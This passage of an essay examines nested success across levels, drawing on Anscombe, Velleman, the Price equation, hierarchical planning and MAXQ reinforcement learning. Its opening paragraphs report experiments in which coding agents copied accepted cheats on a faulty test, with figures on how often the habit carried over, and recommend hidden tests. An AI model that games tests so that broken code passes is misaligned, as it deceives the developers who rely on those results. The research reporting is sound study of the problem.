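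It is less clear how far the habit carries over to new work. When agents continued in the same conversation after seeing a cheat accepted, they cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one accepted. Fresh agents given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

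All the experiments involved programming problems with a faulty test, and most used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Hu and colleagues had found that an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it has also passed hidden tests. An agent can't write code to fit tests it hasn't seen, so acceptance would depend more on whether the code works.

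## What it means for one success to be nested in another

When a model passes every test with code that doesn't work, it succeeds at one level and fails at another. A developer who rewards it for passing assumes that the smaller success brings the larger one. People assume the same when they say that if you get the details right, the result will follow. They assume the reverse when they infer from a good result that the details must have been right. Neither assumption follows from the fact that the details are part of the result.

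### Four meanings of "level"

One success can be at a higher level than another in at least four ways. It may cover more time, as a good year covers more than a good day. It may be the end that the other is a means to, as when a cook sharpens a knife to carve a roast. It may include the other as a part, as a dinner includes a soup. Or it may be the same event under a broader description.

*The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) quotes an example of broader description from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone puts ink on paper, and in doing so writes something, signs their name and joins a petition to a governor. Nothing more has to happen between the signing and the joining. These are all descriptions of one event, and the broader ones include more of its surroundings.

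These four relations are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A chess player's opening is shorter than the game, is part of it, and is a means to winning it. But one relation can hold without another. Sharpening the knife is a means to making dinner but not part of the dinner. When a chess player deliberately gives up a pawn to win the game, a loss in one part is a means to success in the whole. An observer who counted every lost piece as a failure would mistake this plan for a blunder.

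Each kind of level raises a different problem. With days and years, the question is whether good days simply add up to a good year. With means and ends, the means may not work. With narrower and broader descriptions of an action, the action may not fit the broader description because of its circumstances. For instance, signing a sheet doesn't add a name to a petition if the organisers have already sent the petition off.

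### Guarantees, nesting and independence

The same definitions apply to all four kinds of level. An *upward guarantee* means that success at the finer level ensures success at the coarser level. For example, a tennis player who wins every set wins the match. A *downward guarantee* means that success at the coarser level implies that the finer-level parts succeeded. For example, a relay team can win only if all four runners finish their legs, although finishing them doesn't ensure a win.

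Two successes are *nested* if both guarantees hold. For example, a combination lock opens if and only if every digit is right. Two successes are *independent* if learning whether one occurred leaves the probability of the other unchanged.

Suppose a host keeps a record of 100 dinners. All the dishes were good at 40 of them, the evening was good at 50, and both were good at 35.

| | Good evening | Bad evening | Total |
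|---|---|---|---|
| All dishes good | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| At least one bad dish | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Five evenings went badly although every dish was good, and 15 went well despite a bad dish, so neither success guarantees the other and the two aren't nested. They aren't independent, though. The evening succeeded 87.5% of the time when all the dishes did (35 of 40) and 25% of the time when at least one dish failed (15 of 60). If the two had been independent, both figures would have been 50%, the overall success rate for evenings.

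How the evening went is also evidence about the dishes. Someone who knows the totals but hasn't heard how a particular dinner went should put the chance that all its dishes were good at 40%. That chance rises to 70% if they learn the evening was good and falls to 10% if they learn it was bad.

Most cases are like this one. With the same totals, the number of dinners where both the dishes and the evening were good could be anything from 0 to 40. A downward guarantee is impossible because there were more good evenings than dinners with all good dishes. Only 40 would give an upward guarantee, and only 20 would make the successes independent. The other 39 values give neither. This count doesn't show how often each value occurs, but a guarantee allows no exceptions and independence requires two percentages to match exactly. Both are rare outside games and locks.

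A record like the host's can refute a guarantee but can't establish one. Even if all 40 dinners with good dishes had been good evenings, the real risk of a bad evening could still be 7%, because a host with that risk would have 40 successes in a row about one time in twenty. We can be sure of a guarantee only if we have a reason for it, such as the rules of tennis or, in automated planning, a proof about how a plan's outline relates to its details.

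The host could also guarantee that good dishes make a good evening by defining a good evening as one where every dish is good. The two successes would then be perfectly nested, but only because the definition leaves out whether the guests enjoyed themselves.

A larger success can depend entirely on its parts even when no single part is evidence about it. For example, say the host only wants the starter and the main course to be different, and the cook tosses a coin for each course to choose between beef and fish. The guest of honour counts a course as a success if it is beef. Learning that the starter was beef leaves the chance of a varied menu at a half, so the starter's success is independent of the menu's. The same is true of the main course, but the two courses together determine whether the menu is varied.

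### Ends that serve other ends

The idea that small successes belong inside larger ones goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which arranges human activities by their aims. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship and strategy at victory. Some activities come under others, as bridle-making comes under riding because riders need bridles. Riding and every other military action come under strategy in turn. Aristotle concludes that the higher ends are preferable, because people pursue the lower ones for their sake.

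The coarser level determines what counts as success at the finer one. A bridle-maker should listen to riders about what makes a good bridle, and a beautiful bridle that injures the horse is a bad one. If nobody knew what bridles were for, it would be hard to say whether any bridle was a success. Albus's definition of success rests on the same idea, since it counts only subgoals that support the ultimate goal.

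But Aristotle's ranking of ends doesn't establish how often success at a lower end leads to success at a higher one. Riders can set the standard for bridles even if their army loses every battle. The ranking explains why people want a good bridle, but it would be a further claim to say that having one guarantees success at a higher end.

### One action under several descriptions

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a closer connection between levels. A man is moving his arm up and down. If we ask why, he answers that he is working a pump. He is working the pump to refill a house's water supply with contaminated water, and he is refilling the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer gives the intention behind the action as the previous answer described it.

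According to *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Anscombe holds that the man performs one action that falls under a series of descriptions, not four actions in a row. Millgram compares the descriptions to Russian dolls. Anscombe's account seems to support nesting in the strict sense, because if pumping and refilling the supply are the same action, it is hard to see how one could succeed without the other.

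A man can succeed at pumping without succeeding at refilling the supply, because the wider description of his action is true only in the right circumstances. Pumping is refilling the supply if the pipe is sound. If the pipe has burst, he still pumps successfully but refills nothing, so there is no second success for the first to be identical with. Anscombe's claim that there is one action therefore applies only when the wider description is true.

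Sometimes the wider description becomes true only later. Anscombe asks when the man poisons the inhabitants. They may not drink the water until the evening, after he has gone home. He can finish pumping, and do it well, before it is settled whether he has poisoned anybody.

The series of answers also depends on what the agent believes. Anscombe doesn't accept that someone is going upstairs to get a camera if he knows it is in the basement. But according to Millgram, she seems to allow that an ignorant person could believe a dignified official could cancel an eclipse. Such a person could answer every "why?" sensibly and still have no chance of success. So the answers show how the agent thinks the levels fit together, and the agent may be wrong.

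Even the agent understands only up to a point how his action would bring about what he wants. In Millgram's version, the people in the house are the government, and the man hopes that killing them will lead to a utopia. He has some idea of how poisoned water would bring down a government, but not of how that would produce a utopia. Millgram therefore treats bringing down the government as the widest description of the action, and the utopia as only something the man hopes for.

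An action also has wider descriptions that the agent never intended. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* mentions Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with the same blow. He did what he meant to do under the narrower description, but the blow was a disaster under the wider one. One has to choose a description before saying whether the action succeeded at a coarser level, and the facts about the blow don't determine which one to choose.

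A person's purposes don't all have to lead to the same final purpose. Anscombe criticises the Aristotelian proof that human actions have a final end, because every chain of purposes could stop somewhere without all of them stopping in the same place, just as every road may end in a town without all ending in the same one. A cook may want tonight's dinner to succeed for the sake of a career, and want to be home by midnight for the sake of a child. There may then be no single highest level at which to judge the evening.

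### Other routes and wasted means

A means and an end are nested only if the end is impossible without the means and the means is enough to bring about the end, but usually neither condition holds.

The same end can often come about in another way. Rain can fill the water tank while the man rests, and an army can win on foot. Conversation may have saved some of the host's 15 good evenings with a bad dish. If we know that the man refilled the tank *by pumping*, we know that he pumped, but only because we have already specified how he filled it. Someone who finds the tank full can infer only that it was filled in one of the possible ways, which include luck.

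A means can also succeed while the end it serves fails, as when the bridle is perfect but the general surrenders, or the doctor gives the right drug but the patient dies. Aristotle allows for this in *Topics*, where he says that a doctor or public speaker has an adequate grasp of the art if he "omits none of the available means". This standard doesn't require the patient to recover or the audience to agree. Sosa similarly judges that an archer's shot can be skilful even if the wind carries the arrow away. The more steps that must all work, the more ways there are for a successful step to fail to achieve the end.

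Counting a means as successful only if its end follows would keep the upward guarantee, but it would remove the main practical reason for judging small successes, which is that people can check them early enough to do something about them. The bridle would count as a success only if the army won, so the bridle-maker would have to wait until the end of the war to find out whether it was a good bridle. Two identical bridles on opposite sides would also be judged differently.

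### Altruists who lose in every group

In the host's record, good dishes at least made a good evening more likely. With comparative success, failure in every part can go together with success in the whole. Biologists who study altruism have a standard example. An altruist here is an organism that helps its whole group at a cost to itself, and its fitness is its number of offspring. Suppose that an organism's fitness is

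1 + 2 × (share of altruists in its group) − 0.2 if it is an altruist

There are two groups of 100, one with 80% altruists and the other with 20%. The offspring take after their parents and replace them.

| | Mostly altruists | Few altruists | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Offspring per altruist | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
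| Altruists afterwards | 192 of 244 | 24 of 136 | 216 of 380 |
| Share at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share afterwards | 78.7% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

In each group, non-altruists have more offspring than altruists, because they get the same help without giving up any offspring to help others. The altruists' share therefore falls in both groups. But their overall share rises from 50% to 56.8%, because the group with more altruists grows much faster and most altruists are in it.

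Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger proportion of known cases died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the proportion was larger in China. This is possible only if a larger share of Italy's cases were in the age groups where death was more likely. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do better than one-boxers whatever is in the opaque box, but far worse on average.

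The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the two effects in the altruist example. Let *s* be the share of altruists in a group and *w* the group's growth, meaning its average number of offspring per member. For groups that start at the same size, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, give the equation as

(average *w*) × (overall change in *s*) = Cov(*w*, *s*) + average of (*w* × change in *s* within the group)

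Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it, one multiplies *w* by *s* for each group, averages the results, and subtracts the average *w* times the average *s*. Here *w* is 2.44 in the first group and 1.36 in the second, so its average is 1.9. The covariance is

(2.44 × 0.8 + 1.36 × 0.2) / 2 − 1.9 × 0.5 = 1.112 − 0.95 = 0.162

The first term is positive because the group with more altruists grows faster. The last term is negative because the altruists' share falls inside each group. It is −0.032 in both groups, so the average is also −0.032. Adding the two terms gives 0.130, and dividing by 1.9 gives 0.068, which is the rise in the altruists' overall share from 50% to 56.8%.

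The equation also shows that the reversal requires the groups to have different shares of altruists, and the group with more altruists to grow faster by enough to outweigh the fall in the altruists' share within each group. If both groups had started with 50% altruists, the covariance would have been zero, and the altruists' share would have fallen to 47.4% in each group and overall.

Chuang and colleagues produced the effect with two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. Only one strain made the substance that switched on resistance to an antibiotic in both. The researchers mixed the strains in different proportions and grew them with the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. The producers' share didn't rise in any mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew much larger. As a result, the producers' overall share across ten pooled mixtures rose, by an amount that averaged 10.5 percentage points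 over 19 trials.

In nature nobody prepares groups with such different proportions, so Chuang and colleagues also tested whether chance could produce them. They diluted a mixture so heavily that each new group started from very few cells, and some groups happened to get mostly producers. They then let the groups grow, pooled them, and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the producers' share rose from 10% to more than 95%.

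The result depends on when we measure success. Chuang and colleagues note that if the cultures grow until they can't grow any further, groups with many producers and groups with few end up about the same size, and the effect disappears. In the two-group example, the altruists lead after one generation, but if the groups never mixed, the altruists' share would eventually fall towards zero in both groups and therefore overall.

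The levels conflict less if we count offspring instead of shares. The altruists in the two groups have 192 and 24 offspring, which add up to 216. They seem to fail only because we compare them with their neighbours. Totals for the parts always add up to the total for the whole, but shares and rankings don't, and much of what people call success depends on ranking.

### What counts as a group's success

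The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober give an example in which the altruists' share rises from 50% to 51.6%. They say, roughly, that the altruists succeed as groups and fail as individuals. In their view, selection between groups favours altruism, selection within groups favours selfishness, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, objects that Sober and Wilson never use a figure for the fitness of a group. They calculate the fitness of altruists and non-altruists in each group and add up the offspring. The Price equation does include each group's growth, but only as an average over its members. In the example with two groups, the average altruist has 2.16 offspring and the average non-altruist 1.64, so one could equally say that altruists succeed as individuals because most of them have helpful neighbours.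 Gildenhuys is right that the arithmetic doesn't require a separate kind of success belonging to groups, but it doesn't rule one out either.

The Price equation can also make groups appear to matter when they don't. Suppose that fast deer have two offspring and slow deer have one, whatever herd they live in. If one herd is 80% fast and another is 20% fast, the faster herd grows more, and the covariance between herds is 0.09 out of a total of 0.25. Treating that covariance as the effect of group selection would attribute over a third of the change to group selection, although no deer benefits from its herd. *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (Okasha, 2004) compares three ways of dividing selection between levels and finds none wholly satisfactory. One has this fault, and the other two imply that group selection can operate even when all the groups are equally fit.

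Okasha also cautions that a group's success can mean either the number of new members it produces or the number of new groups, as Bourrat (2023) explains in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*. The group with more altruists does better by the first measure, with 244 offspring against 136. There may be nothing to compare by the second, because all the organisms in Sober and Wilson's model mix before forming new groups, so no group has daughter groups of its own.

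Okasha holds that a group's success in producing new groups need not be related to the success of its members. In some multicellular algae, for example, certain cells specialise in keeping the colony alive and others in reproduction, so a colony can have many descendants even though most of its cells have none.

Bourrat replies that if a group consists only of its members, its success must depend on theirs, even if nobody knows how. The two can seem unrelated because researchers measure them over different periods or in different environments. In the long run, a lineage that keeps producing more colonies also produces more cells.

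Bourrat allows for an exception when groups can grow without limit. Suppose one type of group always produces two daughter groups, each three times its own size, and another always produces three, each twice its own size. After five generations, both types have 7,776 times as many members as at the start, but the first has 32 groups and the second has 243. Real groups can rarely keep growing like this, though Bourrat thinks species might be an exception, since some split into new species more readily than others.

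Bourrat's argument is convincing, but it shows that a group's success depends on its members, not that their success guarantees the group's. The varied menu also depended only on its two courses. Complete knowledge of the members may be enough to work out how the group will do, but someone who knows only that one cell did well may learn little about the colony.

### Whether a good life is a sum of good moments

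Offspring add up, whatever one thinks of groups, but the good in a person's life may not. The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that a life's value isn't the sum of how well the person is doing at each moment.

Velleman compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and improves until it ends in a peaceful retirement, while the other starts happily and gets steadily worse. Suppose we rate the quarters of the improving life 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of the declining life 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 20, but Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, uses the name "shape of a life hypothesis" for the view that an upward slope makes a life better.

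A defender of adding up may suspect that people don't take the ratings seriously and assume that joy and misery are more intense in later life. Velleman thinks people would instead explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse. He adds that when we read about a happy childhood in the first chapters of a biography, we don't conclude that the subject is already fifteen years ahead.

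Another possibility is that later years count for more. Velleman attributes this kind of view to the philosopher Michael Slote, who compared a politician who succeeds late with one who succeeds early and then loses power. If so, we could still calculate a life's value by giving each period a weight. Velleman replies that a politician offered ten good years would probably not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but would care whether they came after a long rise or before a decline.

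In Velleman's view, how good a life is depends on more than how well off the person is at each moment and whether things get better or worse over time. Suppose a politician struggles for years and then either wins high office or wins the lottery and retires. He may be equally well off at every moment in both versions, so the ratings of those moments are the same and come in the same order. But the election makes his struggles worthwhile, while the lottery makes them unnecessary. If that difference affects how good his life is, no formula that uses only the ratings and their order can be right.

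Velleman makes the same point about marriage. Ten unhappy years may end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or the first marriage may recover and become just as happy. Velleman thinks the recovery is better, and not only because it fulfils the original desire to make the marriage work. He imagines that the person had always wanted just as strongly to start again with somebody else. Each outcome then fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other, but he still prefers the one in which the person's efforts succeeded.

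His explanation is that we judge a moment by what is happening then and leave out how it interacts with other moments. We do the same when we judge somebody's finances separately from their health. A million dollars may do less for a person who is too ill to spend it, so adding a score for wealth to a score for health can give the wrong answer. Similarly, a bad year that later proves to have taught something valuable was still bad at the time, but it does less damage to the life as a whole.

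Velleman also denies that a moment's value is its share of the value of the whole life, because people live one moment at a time as well as having a life to look back on. He concludes that a person has two separate interests, in doing well now and in having a good life, and that neither is a rough estimate of the other. He thinks a cow has only the first interest, because it can't think of itself as lasting through time and so can't care how its life goes. If he is right, whether an agent has a coarser level of success at all can depend on what it can care about.

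Days and lives aren't nested even on the view Velleman rejects, that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. On that view there is an upward guarantee, because a life in which every moment is good must be good, but no downward guarantee, because a good life can include many bad days. Velleman denies a weaker claim than nesting, that a complete list of how well each moment went would settle how well the life went.

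*A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends the claim that a life's value depends solely on the value of each of its moments, using a general account of what makes a moment good. A defender of this claim can deny that the moments in Velleman's examples are equally good. A couple who have saved their marriage may be better off on an ordinary Tuesday than a couple who have just met, because what the first couple have that day is the result of years of effort. The ratings would then differ, and adding them up could give the answer Velleman wants.

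Velleman would object that how well someone is doing at a moment depends only on that moment. He points out that we don't think a person's miserable youth was less miserable because their hopes came true later. This is a good argument against letting the future change the value of the past, but a weaker one against letting the past add to the value of the present. If the past does add value, though, an observer couldn't judge how good a Tuesday in a marriage is without knowing the marriage's history.

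The philosopher Richard Kraut gives a different reply in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*. He recommends adding up the good in a life and subtracting the bad, and thinks the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience. On this view, we can judge each day without knowing the rest of the life. The view also explains many of Velleman's cases, since people usually feel proud of a struggle that paid off. But if the politician won his election only through a counting error that nobody ever discovers, Kraut's view implies that the error takes nothing away from his life, though people who share Velleman's intuitions will probably think it does.

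## When success at one level guarantees success at another

In some settings simpler than a human life, researchers can prove how success at one level relates to success at another. Two examples are automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions in advance, and reinforcement learning. In both, programmers divide a large problem into smaller ones to save work. They then need to know whether good solutions to the small problems combine into a good solution to the large one.

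### Coarse plans and detailed plans

In *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies*, Fink explains how outlines work using a plan for boiling a cup of water: fill the cup, put it in a microwave and turn the microwave on. The plan leaves out opening the door before putting the cup in and closing it afterwards. These steps are necessary, but it is easier to settle on the microwave first and think about the door later.

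Planning programs can work in the same way. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. Putting the cup in the microwave, for example, requires the door to be open. The programmer makes a coarse version of the problem by marking some preconditions as less important, and the program ignores these at first. Once it has a plan that works in the coarse version, it restores the ignored preconditions and adds steps to meet them.

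This can save a lot of searching. Suppose a program has three possible actions at each step and the shortest detailed plan has 12 steps. There are 3^12 = 531,441 sequences of that length. If a coarse plan splits the problem into four gaps of three steps each, the program has to try at most 27 sequences for each gap, or 108 in all, besides finding the coarse plan. The saving shrinks if the gaps affect each other. If the program has to solve two of them together, it may have to try 3^6 = 729 sequences for that pair, and 783 in all. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, conclude that the most important factor is whether the coarse version breaks the problem into smaller, independent problems.

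### Two properties of plans

The method works best when the program never has to abandon a coarse solution. Bacchus and Yang (1991) named this ideal case in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A way of ignoring details has this property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, the program can complete every coarse solution by adding details.

A kitchen with a hob and a microwave whose door has jammed doesn't have this property. The plan to put the cup in the microwave works in the coarse version, which ignores the door. In the detailed version, the problem can still be solved by boiling the water in a pan on the hob. But no extra steps will get the cup into the microwave, so the program has to give up its coarse plan and look for another. If the kitchen had no hob, it would not be a counterexample, because the problem would have no detailed solution.

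The *monotonic property* means that every problem with a detailed solution also has a coarse solution that the program can expand, level by level, into a detailed one. The expanded plan keeps all the coarse steps, and if one coarse step made another possible, it still does.

Yang and Tenenberg's *ABTWEAK* describes a robot that has to carry a box into the next room. It picks up the box, goes to the door, puts the box down, opens the door, picks the box up again and goes through. If the program ignores whether the door is open, the robot doesn't need to put the box down, so the coarse plan is to pick up the box, go to the door and go through.

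Yang and Tenenberg prove that their planner has the monotonic property whichever preconditions the programmer decides to ignore. A detailed plan that works still works if its steps require less. Some steps, such as putting the box down, were there only to meet the ignored preconditions, so the program can drop them, leaving a coarse plan. So if there is no coarse plan, there is no detailed plan either. Yang and Tenenberg point out that the converse is false, because some coarse plans can't be developed into detailed plans that work.

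Both properties resemble the guarantees that make successes nested, but they concern which plans exist rather than what happens when someone carries out a plan. An upward guarantee would mean that if every step goes well, the water boils. The monotonic property means only that if there is a correct detailed plan, there is also a correct outline. A downward guarantee would mean that if the water boiled, every step must have gone well. The downward refinement property means only that the outline can be completed in some way. The program may still take a long time to find the detailed plan, the person in the kitchen may not follow it, and the microwave may break down halfway through.

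### How often coarse plans can be completed

Bacchus and Yang also found a condition that guarantees the downward refinement property. Roughly, the agent must be able to change the ignored details however it needs to without disturbing anything in the coarse plan. A working microwave door meets this condition because a person can open or close it without moving the cup. They turned the condition into a test that a program can run quickly on a list of the available actions.

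The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The coarse plan mentions holding the box, but the robot has to put the box down to open the door. This disturbs something in the coarse plan, but the robot can restore it by picking the box up again.

Bacchus and Yang report that the downward refinement property often fails in practice. In experiments with two planning programs, coarse plans made the search faster only where the programs could complete most of them. In other cases, starting with a coarse plan sometimes made the search slower than planning without one.

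Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, calculated how the amount of search depends on the chance that a plan has a workable version at the next level of detail. Coarse plans help a lot if this chance is very high, because the program makes few false starts. They also help if the chance is very low, because false starts end quickly. They help less when the chance is in between, because many plans look promising for several levels and then fail.

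Suppose each plan has ten possible versions at the next level, and half of these can be taken a level further. A program that starts from a hopeless coarse plan will find about 5 promising versions at the next level, 25 at the level after that and 125 at the third, and may have to reject them all. If only one version in twenty could be taken further, the program would find on average half a promising version at the next level and a quarter at the one after, so it would soon give up and try another coarse plan. This rarely helps with real problems, because plans usually have so many possible versions that each one's chance of going further would have to be tiny.

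Bacchus and Yang also found that planning usually goes better when the chance of success rises as the plan becomes more detailed, so that most failures come early. For example, a host planning a dinner should find out what the guests eat before choosing the garnish.

Another remedy is to keep a summary of the troublesome details in the coarse version. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, give the example of shipping goods from a warehouse to a café. The detailed version includes every road, the weather, and the need to unload the shipment and get a signature. The coarse version includes only the main routes, a single "deliver" action, and whether the shipment has priority. One route passes through a place that is off limits in bad weather or for express shipments. The coarse version uses priority to stand for both conditions and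 keeps priority shipments off that route.

Banihashemi and colleagues call a coarse version *sound* if, among other things, every coarse plan that is certain to work has a detailed version that is also certain to work. They call it *complete* if a coarse plan is certain to work whenever it has a detailed version that is certain to work. Soundness provides the guarantee that planners need from the downward refinement property, but only as far as the detailed version is accurate. For example, the van can still get stuck if a road closes and nobody updates the map.

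### Plans that work but are far too long

Even when a program can complete every coarse plan, the resulting plan may be very inefficient. Bäckström and Jonsson show this in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (1995) with an abstract puzzle that works like a row of lamps arranged in pairs. The two lamps in the first pair can switch on and off freely. In every later pair, the left lamp can switch only while both lamps in the previous pair are off, and the right lamp only while both are on. All the lamps start off, and the goal is to light the last pair.

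The sensible method is to light the left lamp of the last pair while the previous pair is still off, then light the previous pair in the same way, and finally light the right lamp of the last pair. The program switches each lamp only once, so a puzzle with *n* lamps takes *n* steps.

A program that starts with the right lamp of the last pair has to light the previous pair first, then put that pair out before it can light the left lamp. Putting a pair out takes as many steps as lighting it, and the same happens at every earlier pair. So each extra pair doubles the number of steps and adds two, which gives 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 steps in all.

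| Lamps | Steps, left lamp first | Steps, right lamp first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 62 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 40 | 40 | 2,097,150 |

The two methods come from two coarse versions of the puzzle that differ only in which lamp of each pair the program considers first. Both versions have the downward refinement property. A planner that uses no coarse version can solve the puzzle quickly by following the simple rule of relying on steps already in the plan before adding new ones.

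Bäckström and Jonsson examined two programs that design coarse versions automatically, and neither avoids the problem. One may choose either version arbitrarily. The other, designed by Bacchus and Yang, prefers versions whose plans are likely to have a workable completion, but here plans from both versions are certain to have one. Bäckström and Jonsson also prove that choosing the order that allows the shortest plan is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can always do it.

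The downward refinement property therefore guarantees success only if any plan that eventually reaches the goal counts as a success. Someone who needs the lamps on by evening could have a coarse plan that is certain to turn them on eventually but also certain to miss the deadline.

### Splitting the value of a taxi ride

Reinforcement learning measures success by total reward, so a plan can score lower for taking more steps. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich describes a method for dividing this total among the parts of a task. His example is a taxi in a grid of 25 squares, which has to pick up a passenger at one of four places and deliver the passenger to one of them. Every action gives a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger gives a reward of 20.

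The programmer divides the whole job into getting the passenger and delivering the passenger. Each of these includes driving to a place, which in turn consists of single moves. The value of a task is then the value of the subtask the taxi is about to do plus the reward it expects for finishing the larger task afterwards:

value of task = value of next subtask + value of finishing the task after that

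Suppose the passenger is one square north of the taxi, and the destination is seven moves from there. The taxi needs one move, a pick-up, seven moves and a drop-off. These ten actions subtract 10 from the reward of 20, leaving a total of 10. Applying the formula at each level gives the same total as a sum of four parts.

| Part | What it includes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The next move | One square north | −1 |
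| Finishing the drive | Nothing, as the taxi has arrived | 0 |
| Finishing getting the passenger | The pick-up | −1 |
| Finishing the whole job | Seven moves, the drop-off and the reward of 20 | 12 |
| Total | | 10 |

Getting the passenger earns −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, so even a perfect pick-up is a loss if we count only the rewards during it. It is still worth doing because of the 12 that comes later.

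Dietterich proves that this division works for every policy that fits the programmer's subtasks, whether good or bad. So it doesn't establish that the best way to do each part is also the best way to do the whole.

Dietterich distinguishes two standards. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the programmer's subtasks gets more total reward. A policy is *recursively optimal* if it does each subtask in the best way for that subtask, given how it does the smaller subtasks inside it. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best possible, because the programmer's division of the job may rule out the best policy.

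### The best way out of a room

The two standards can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors and reach a goal outside, and every move counts as 1.

| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Whole journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If the robot's first subtask is to leave the room in as few moves as possible, it takes the near door. Its next subtask is to reach the goal, and it takes the shortest route from there. It has done both subtasks perfectly, so its policy is recursively optimal. But the whole journey through the near door takes 10 moves, while a hierarchically optimal policy would take 7.

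According to Dietterich, earlier researchers hadn't noticed this problem because their subtasks could end in only one way. If the room had only one door, the rest of the journey would be the same however the robot reached it, so the quickest way out of the room would always be part of the quickest journey. This suggests that improving a part improves the whole if every way of doing the part leaves the agent in the same position for what comes next. For example, a better soup improves the dinner if it takes the same time to make and leaves the kitchen in the same state, but perhaps not if it delays the roast by an hour.

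With more than one door, the programmer can fix the subtask by giving each door a penalty based on what follows after the robot leaves by it. Suppose the penalty is 8 for the near door and 3 for the far one. The total penalty for leaving is then 2 + 8 = 10 by the near door and 4 + 3 = 7 by the far door, so the robot picks the far door. Dietterich calls these added penalties pseudo-rewards, because the program uses them only for learning the subtask and doesn't count them in the total for the whole job.

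However, finding the numbers 8 and 3 requires having already solved the rest of the problem. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin in which the program guesses the values, solves the subtasks using them, works out from the result what each door is worth, and repeats the process with the new values. Dean and Lin proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it can take as long as solving the whole problem without subtasks. Dietterich usually took a simpler approach, giving every acceptable way of ending a subtask the value 0 and every other way a large penalty, such as −100.

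Allowing the wrong ending for a subtask can keep the robot from ever reaching its goal, not just waste a few moves. Suppose the goal is in a second room, and the programmer says that the subtask there ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. Unless the robot is already close to the goal, the quickest way to finish is to go back through the door. It then has to leave the first room again, and it repeats this loop forever, even though it completes each subtask in the fewest possible moves.

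### What it costs to look ahead

Valuing the doors correctly also makes the subtask harder to reuse. Suppose the goal moves, so that it is now 3 moves from the near door and 8 from the far door. The journey then takes 2 + 3 = 5 moves by the near door and 4 + 8 = 12 by the far one. The table compares three robots that each make one journey to each goal.

| How the robot chooses a door | First goal | Second goal | Total moves |
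|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the nearest | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Uses the values for the first goal | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Uses different values for each goal | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The robot that adjusts its values makes the shortest journeys, but it has to know where the goal is while it learns to leave the room, and it has to learn what to do for each goal separately. The robot that always takes the nearest door needs to know only its own position. It can learn once how to leave the room and use the same skill for any later task. The robot with fixed values does worst because it still chooses exits using values from a previous task.

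Dietterich concludes that there is a direct trade-off. Ignoring the larger task makes a subtask quick to learn and easy to reuse, but taking the larger task into account can improve the whole policy. He recommends starting with subtasks that ignore the larger task and correcting them where necessary.

Dietterich's experiments give some support to this advice. In one navigation task, his method learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning when each subtask ignored irrelevant information, but much more slowly than Q-learning when the subtasks had to keep track of everything. Once the robot could reconsider its choice of subtask at every move, the policy it learned took about one move more on average than the best policy. In a larger maze, the method learned about ten times as fast as Q-learning, though Dietterich doesn't know whether it had finished learning. The loss from judging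 subtasks separately was small in the navigation task, but he warns that it can be large elsewhere.

### Rewarding subordinates for their own tasks

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* takes the separation of levels further. Its program is a hierarchy of many small learners, called managers. Each manager sets tasks for the one below and rewards or punishes it. Only the lowest managers can move the agent, and the highest manager has to achieve the goal of the whole program.

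In their maze, each manager is responsible for an area, and each manager below it for a quarter of that area. A manager can command the one below to move the agent north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area, or to search for the goal in the current one. At first, the commands mean nothing to the lower managers. They learn what each command means by finding out which actions earn a reward after it.

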